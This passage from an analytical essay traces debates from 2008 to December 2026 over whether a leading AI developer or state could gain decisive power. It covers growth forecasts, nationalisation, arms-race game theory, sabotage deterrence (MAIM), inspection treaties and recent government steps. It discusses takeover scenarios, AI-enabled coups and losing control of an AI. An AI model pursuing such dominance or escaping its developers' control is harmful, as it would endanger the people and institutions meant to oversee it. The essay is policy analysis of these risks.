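In their model, if AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth accelerates but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, output becomes infinite, but only around 2060, when machines have taken over the last weak links. The paper is preliminary, and it relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks companies automated in which years, a step the two economists themselves call "heroic".

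Binder accepts that some tasks may be hard to automate, but he expects them to matter less. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. That limit would not rule out Davidson's scenario, because if American output grew twentyfold while everyone else's stayed the same, the American share of world output would rise from 25% to 87%. However, it would matter a great deal if the last tasks took decades to automate, because other countries would have time to copy the automation of the rest.

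The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists that ended in February 2026. The median economist expected the American economy to grow at 2.5% a year. The economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms people at many tasks and robots can do nearly all industrial work faster than people can. Their median forecast for growth in that scenario was 3.5% a year in 2050, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%. The obstacles to growth they mentioned were slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and political conflict.

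At 7% growth a year, output doubles about every ten years. The economy that Davidson described as 14 years ahead would then be 2.6 times as large as its rival instead of 1.5 times, but it would still produce far less than 99% of world output.

Growth of 3.5% is hard to reconcile with robots that can do nearly all industrial work. Binder thinks anyone who predicts slow growth is predicting that full automation will not happen, but the survey asked the economists to assume nearly full automation. Their forecasts may reflect obstacles that Binder's tables leave out, such as regulation and war. Someone who shared Forethought's podcast interview with Binder thought, reasonably, that he had shown fast growth to be possible but said very little about how likely it was.

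The two sides may disagree partly because the economists forecast GDP, which values goods at their prices, while Binder counts physical output. If robots made factory goods very cheap, those goods would become a smaller part of GDP even as their number grew. A country could then produce many times as many drones as its rivals without a similar increase in its GDP.

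## 2008 to 2026: Whether governments would take over the leader or stop it

A company with a decisive technology could still lose it to its own government. In a November 2008 comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Shulman thought that any American or Chinese president "who understood the issues" would very probably nationalise a company about to release ems (brain emulations).

Hanson himself predicted that ems would drive wages below what a human needs to live on. They would also soon outnumber people, and Shulman expected them to upset the military balance between countries. He thought governments were less likely to knowingly permit this than to let private citizens own nuclear missiles. A government could use national security laws to seize the technology, then run the project on its country's own server farms.

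Shulman thought that social democrats, libertarians or utilitarians, as well as tyrants, might run the kind of state project he had described, using loyal copies to secure the country and then extend its control worldwide. They might do so because sharing the method would give others the chance to do something worse with it. By keeping it secret, the state could disarm the world's dictatorships and prevent a wasteful scramble for the resources of space.

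The plan's weak point is that it relies on nuclear weapons to deter a foreign attack. A rival that expects to lose its weapons within days has much less reason to hold back than one that can expect to survive by waiting. The state would therefore have to hide its project, which is difficult when it has just nationalised a company and taken over the country's server farms.

### Does self-interest still restrain the powerful?

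Hanson thought self-interest would discourage the rich and powerful from wrecking other people's lives, as it always has. Shulman replied that the usual selfish reasons to leave outsiders alone are to trade with them or tax them. Both reasons depend on the outsiders' work being worth something. Once a brain emulation can do a job for less than a human needs to buy food, the human has little to sell, and the materials that keep the human alive may have more profitable uses.

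Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, of which 10 come from its land and mines and 90 from the skill of its people. A neighbour that conquered it could take the 10, but much of the 90 would disappear as people fled, fought or stopped trying. Peaceful trade might easily be worth more to the neighbour than conquest, even before counting the cost of a war. Now suppose ems make the people's work nearly worthless. The neighbour would gain much less from trade, but the land and mines would still be worth at least 10 to someone with robots to work them. The neighbour's main selfish reason for peace would then be the cost of a war, which a military lead would reduce.

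An economist might answer that both sides are better off trading than not trading, even when one of them is worse at everything. This is true, but a conqueror also has the option of taking what the other side has.

Hanson said Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and asked whether any social scientist found them remotely plausible. James Miller said he did, and imagined ten people on an island with limited food, where any one of them might live longest by killing the others. Shulman used the example of North Korea's ruling party. If its top 10,000 members could keep all the world's future resources, each would get about 670,000 times as much as under an equal division among everyone alive in 2008. Shulman would not have been surprised if they took that offer.

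In a calmer and better reply, Hanson wrote that nuclear weapons are useful only for war, whereas ems lower costs, and firms and countries would adopt them because they are profitable. Extinction is relevant only if one imagines a war.

Hanson was probably right about the early years of such a technology, and AI is at that stage now. The leading developers need foreign suppliers, customers and their own staff, and their governments need taxpayers and soldiers. None of them would gain much by attacking the people they depend on. But AI could remove these dependencies one by one, and Hanson gave no selfish reason for restraint that would still apply once they were all gone. Fear of retaliation or of being the next victim might still deter a leader, and some leaders would hold back because they think conquest is wrong.

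A leader might also decide that domination was not worth the trouble. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of arguments about artificial superintelligence (ASI), distinguishes the ability to defeat any rival from the ability to do so with almost no losses. If the United States had only the first ability, it might prefer to keep trading with China, concentrate on its own growth and avoid any risk to American cities. China could reasonably hope for this but would be unwise to rely on it.

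### Hanson on "total tech wars"

Hanson answered Shulman, Yudkowsky and Miller at greater length in "Total Tech Wars", a post of 29 November 2008. He argued that anybody can describe a new technology as a war, because every new technology makes some people richer than others. In a total war, each side believes the other will settle for nothing less than complete victory, so it shares nothing and tolerates little dissent at home. Hanson argued that a total war exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists, so careless predictions of a total war could help to cause one.

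He added that governments have wasted a lot of money on technology races. They are bad at guessing which races they can win, and they overestimate both the advantage of being first and the harm of letting somebody else dominate.

Hanson conceded that a group made rich by a late breakthrough might see itself as fighting a total war and turn its wealth into an overwhelming military advantage. He added that anyone with enough reason to expect this might have to treat the situation as a war too.

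Yudkowsky thought the phrase "total tech war" was inflammatory and preferred "winner take all". He meant only that a technology tends to give somebody the *option* of ruling the world, and a decent winner might not use that option to hurt anyone. Of his three technological landscapes (smooth, steep and with cliffs), he thought Hanson's self-fulfilling prophecy could work only on the steep one, because it is the only one where sharing decides whether anybody wins.

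He was too quick to rule out the smooth case, because a government may start a war if it wrongly believes a rival is about to become unbeatable.

The two men also feared different outcomes. Yudkowsky disliked a future with no singleton (a single decision-making power at the top), because rival powers would waste enormous resources on defence and nobody could stop the cruellest computer owners from torturing the minds they ran. If no project could leap ahead, he hoped ems would set up a constitutional order controlled by majority vote.

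### Miller's arms race and Shulman's treaties

Miller feared that the huge government em projects he expected would draw the American and Chinese armed forces into a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer that they both go slowly and make their ems safe, but each would do better by taking huge risks to win, whatever the other did. He hoped for an American lead so large that China would not compete and the United States could be careful, but China's rapid growth made him doubt this would happen. Hanson replied that there need not be a race to win.

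Shulman saw two ways out of an unstable arms race over a technology that could let one side take everything. Countries could agree on treaties and inspect one another, or they could trust the motives of the leading developer. He preferred treaties. With his state project, he was describing what governments would tend to do without coordination, and he gave these tendencies as the reason to work for openness and agreement.

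### The case for a national lead

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay *Situational Awareness* that the United States and its allies should get superintelligence first. He wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and that a comfortable lead would leave time to slow down for safety. He expected the US government to be running some kind of AI project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps in partnership with companies, a milder version of Shulman's prediction. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended an AI programme like the Manhattan Project.

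In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assumed for the sake of argument, as this case does, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They concluded that the race would then be extremely dangerous for the country that enters it.

The most immediate danger is war. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear weapons, China or Russia would have good reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project finished. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman thought the United States could avoid this risk only if its rivals did not understand the technology, did not know how close the Americans were, or expected to win themselves. Rivals who do not understand the technology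 are not racing, so there is no need to beat them. Keeping rivals from knowing about the project would be very hard because it would require enormous data centres. If rivals expect to win, the race is too close to leave time for safety.

If spies can steal the project's work, the United States has paid for its rivals' research. Better security could prevent this, but it would give the rivals more reason to use force.

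The project might also lose control of its AI. A decisive lead requires very fast progress, since others could otherwise keep up, and the faster the progress, the less time there is to find out whether the AI is safe. Finally, the few people in charge of an AI that can defeat every foreign army would have a similar advantage over their own country. That would make a coup much easier, so a country that raced to protect its democracy from a foreign dictatorship could become a dictatorship itself.

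The argument is strong against anyone who wants superintelligence for the decisive advantage it would give, but much weaker against someone who wants an ordinary technological lead, which Katzke and Futerman do not object to. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how fast AI will improve, since a slower takeoff reduces both the benefit of winning and the danger.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

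In Miller's prisoner's dilemma, a country gains by racing even if it is certain that its rival will not. Katzke and Futerman think the race would be a *trust dilemma*, where a country prefers to hold back as long as its rival does too. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs for each country:

| Its own choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
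| Race | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11%, so even unreliable inspections might give the government enough confidence to hold back.

However, this depends on how much a government expects to gain by racing alone. If we replace the 2 in the table with *w*, the confidence it needs is

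p > 1/(11 − w)

| Value of racing alone (w) | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 9.9 | 91% |
| More than 10 | No confidence is enough |

In the last row, the game has become Miller's prisoner's dilemma. A government might place itself in that row if it is sure it can control its own AI and stay in power.

Another example from Katzke and Futerman is also less reassuring than their table. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. A government concerned only with survival would build. A treaty would change this decision only if it reduced the chance of Chinese cheating to below 10%, so the government would need to be more than 90% confident that China would comply.

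The two sets of numbers suggest that warning a government about its own AI could help a treaty as much as better inspections would, but neither set is evidence about real governments.

Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also reveal other military secrets. Treaties are most likely to work when inspectors can easily tell the banned technology from civilian technology and do not have to search the rest of the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman thought a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on its results.

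This is less convincing now that AI does a growing share of AI research. A company can use the same machines to serve customers or to run automated researchers, and satellite photographs cannot show which. Inspectors would need to know what the machines were running.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the company Scale AI, predicted in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed close to giving its owner control of the world. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

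MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, but it requires a state to act before a rival's project succeeds, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They want states to agree on a series of increasingly severe responses, from covert interference to open attack, so that a small act of sabotage serves as a warning.

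Deterrence works only if a rival can see the project's progress, can stop the project, and acts in time. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, adds that the threatened state must understand where the limit is, believe the threat, and fear it more than it values what it would gain by crossing the limit.

The hardest part of stopping a rival may be seeing how much progress it has made. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two ways a government could misjudge this. The United States might see China stockpiling chips and attack, when China was only preparing a national cloud service. Or it might count the chips correctly but miss a new algorithm that made far better use of them. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though the company was publishing its work. Each side might also fear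 that the other was about to attack by mistake, and strike first.

In their original proposal, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested that states could use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. MIRI pointed out that this is circular, because a state needs something like those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja give three reasons a project could be stopped: data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, the best AI chips come from a fragile supply chain, and security at most AI companies is very poor. MIRI replies that a developer can resume a ruined training run from the last good copy. Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to destroy Iran's uranium enrichment equipment, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. In exercises where players acted as governments, MIRI's analyst often saw the United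 States and China sabotage each other's projects, which slowed progress without halting it.

But a short delay may be enough to prevent a takeover. If the frontrunner is three months ahead and sabotage delays it by three months, its rival can catch up, as long as the rival keeps working and has similar hardware. Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it delays American AI by at least six months, which is twice the gap between open-weight and closed models in December 2026. Sabotage could therefore keep a race close without ending it. This might prevent one country from winning, but it would do little to keep either country from losing control of its AI.

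The third condition, acting in time, depends on how fast AI improves. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a rival should intervene once AI research is fully automated, and expect the path from there to superintelligence to take months or years. If research ran ten times faster than before, a government that took two months to confirm what it saw and decide what to do would allow 20 months of progress at the earlier pace. A developer can also automate its research gradually, so there may be no particular day when full automation begins. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague limits often work. The United States, for example, has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid.

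In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raised other doubts, including whether any state would gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are only months apart. That doubt is reasonable for today's AI, but the earlier arithmetic on automated research shows how a lead of a few months could come to matter much more.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND made perhaps the best objection to the threat itself. A state would lose its AI programme whether it gave in or carried on and was attacked. Since carrying on also offers some chance of success, a threat to destroy only the programme gives the state little reason to stop. The attacker would have to threaten something more valuable, which makes a wider war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force a determined rival to spend money on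 protecting its data centres, and that the rival's refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Even if they are right, this would achieve much less than preventing the attempt.

Delaney later made rough guesses about a case where the United States leads. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three would happen.

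Hanson's warning about total war has some force against MAIM, because under MAIM governments would regard a rival's commercial research as a possible threat to their existence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is already coercive, and that sabotage can be self-defence. This is reasonable if the bid is real, but the Chinese government might be unable to distinguish such a bid from an American company automating its research to sell better software.

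### A plan to slow down

Several groups have since returned to the idea of treaties with inspections, which Shulman preferred. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a full draft treaty. The paper acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections might expose sensitive information, but argues that a race would be worse.

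In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Like its predecessor, it is a story, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors present it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without a deal, but the United States and China agree to ban a runaway intelligence explosion and check each other's compliance. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that change would still be very fast, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

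The plan would deliberately keep any project from getting far ahead of the others. According to Axios' *First look*, several companies in several countries would progress slowly towards superintelligence, and Kokotajlo wants them to publish "everything but the model weights". Hanson had predicted in 2008 that leaks would keep leads small. Kokotajlo had described in 2019 how a project might gain power by hoarding, and he now wants governments to prevent it.

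Governments would also have to find the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the plan's tracking would locate 98.5% of them. The rest should not matter much as long as progress takes very large amounts of computing. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement worried that public research might produce an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict publication. Another replied that if the research were secret, the two governments overseeing it would both know the algorithm, and either could secretly run it. Publishing research helps governments trust each other, but it also helps anyone who has hidden some chips.

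China might not want the deal. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Chinese leaders could understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI under international inspection. Stalin's rejection of the Baruch Plan offers some support for this, though China has less reason to refuse if it expects to lose the race. Kokotajlo told Axios that he thought a good policy was worth recommending even to people who would probably not listen.

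### What governments had done by December 2026

No government is known to have taken control of a leading AI developer. The closest the United States came was a remark by President Trump in June 2026. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take a share. One proposal was for OpenAI to donate stock to a public fund, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. A minority stake would give the public some of the profits but would not let the government direct a company's research, which Shulman saw as the purpose of nationalisation.

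Americans disagreed about whether the government should go that far. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes calls for state control as a regular feature of technological revolutions and opposes them. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction. Ackerman was still calling for nationalisation on 30 October, so it had evidently not happened by then.

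Congress was considering regulation instead. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) described three major proposals, none of which was law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

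A rule that applies only at release could miss Shulman's project, which uses its best workers internally and does not sell them. Evaluators inside the company would have a much better chance of noticing it. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At the rate METR measured in November 2026, the length of task that AI can complete would double five times in those 18 months, a 32-fold increase.

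China has less need to nationalise its developers. Its leading AI companies have close ties to the government and must assist it whenever it asks, according to AI Frontiers. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. The draft covers overseas deployment of restricted models, but leaves out use through websites and apps, and exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. It is a fairly weak attempt to hoard technology, because foreigners could keep the Chinese open-weight models they already have, but the government could stop companies from transferring their best unpublished methods.

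The two governments had also begun to talk. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The US Treasury Secretary said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks included this. None of these steps lets either country inspect the other's data centres, so they fall far short of the treaties Shulman wanted.

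So far, Hanson's predictions about government behaviour have been more accurate than Shulman's. Private companies developed AI and sold it around the world, and customers adopted it because it saved money or was useful. The trillion-dollar government projects that Miller predicted have not appeared, since private investors have provided most of the money. Miller's prediction that Americans would see a race with China has been more accurate. AI Frontiers describes competition with China as one of the few AI issues on which both American parties largely agree, and Hanson warned against this way of thinking.

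Shulman's prediction is harder to judge because it concerned a president who understood the issues and a company about to make most human labour worthless. AI companies have not reached that point. They also voluntarily share some of their most sensitive discoveries, which gives the government less reason to seize them. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography before telling the public. A fairer test would come when a developer no longer needs human researchers, which Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.
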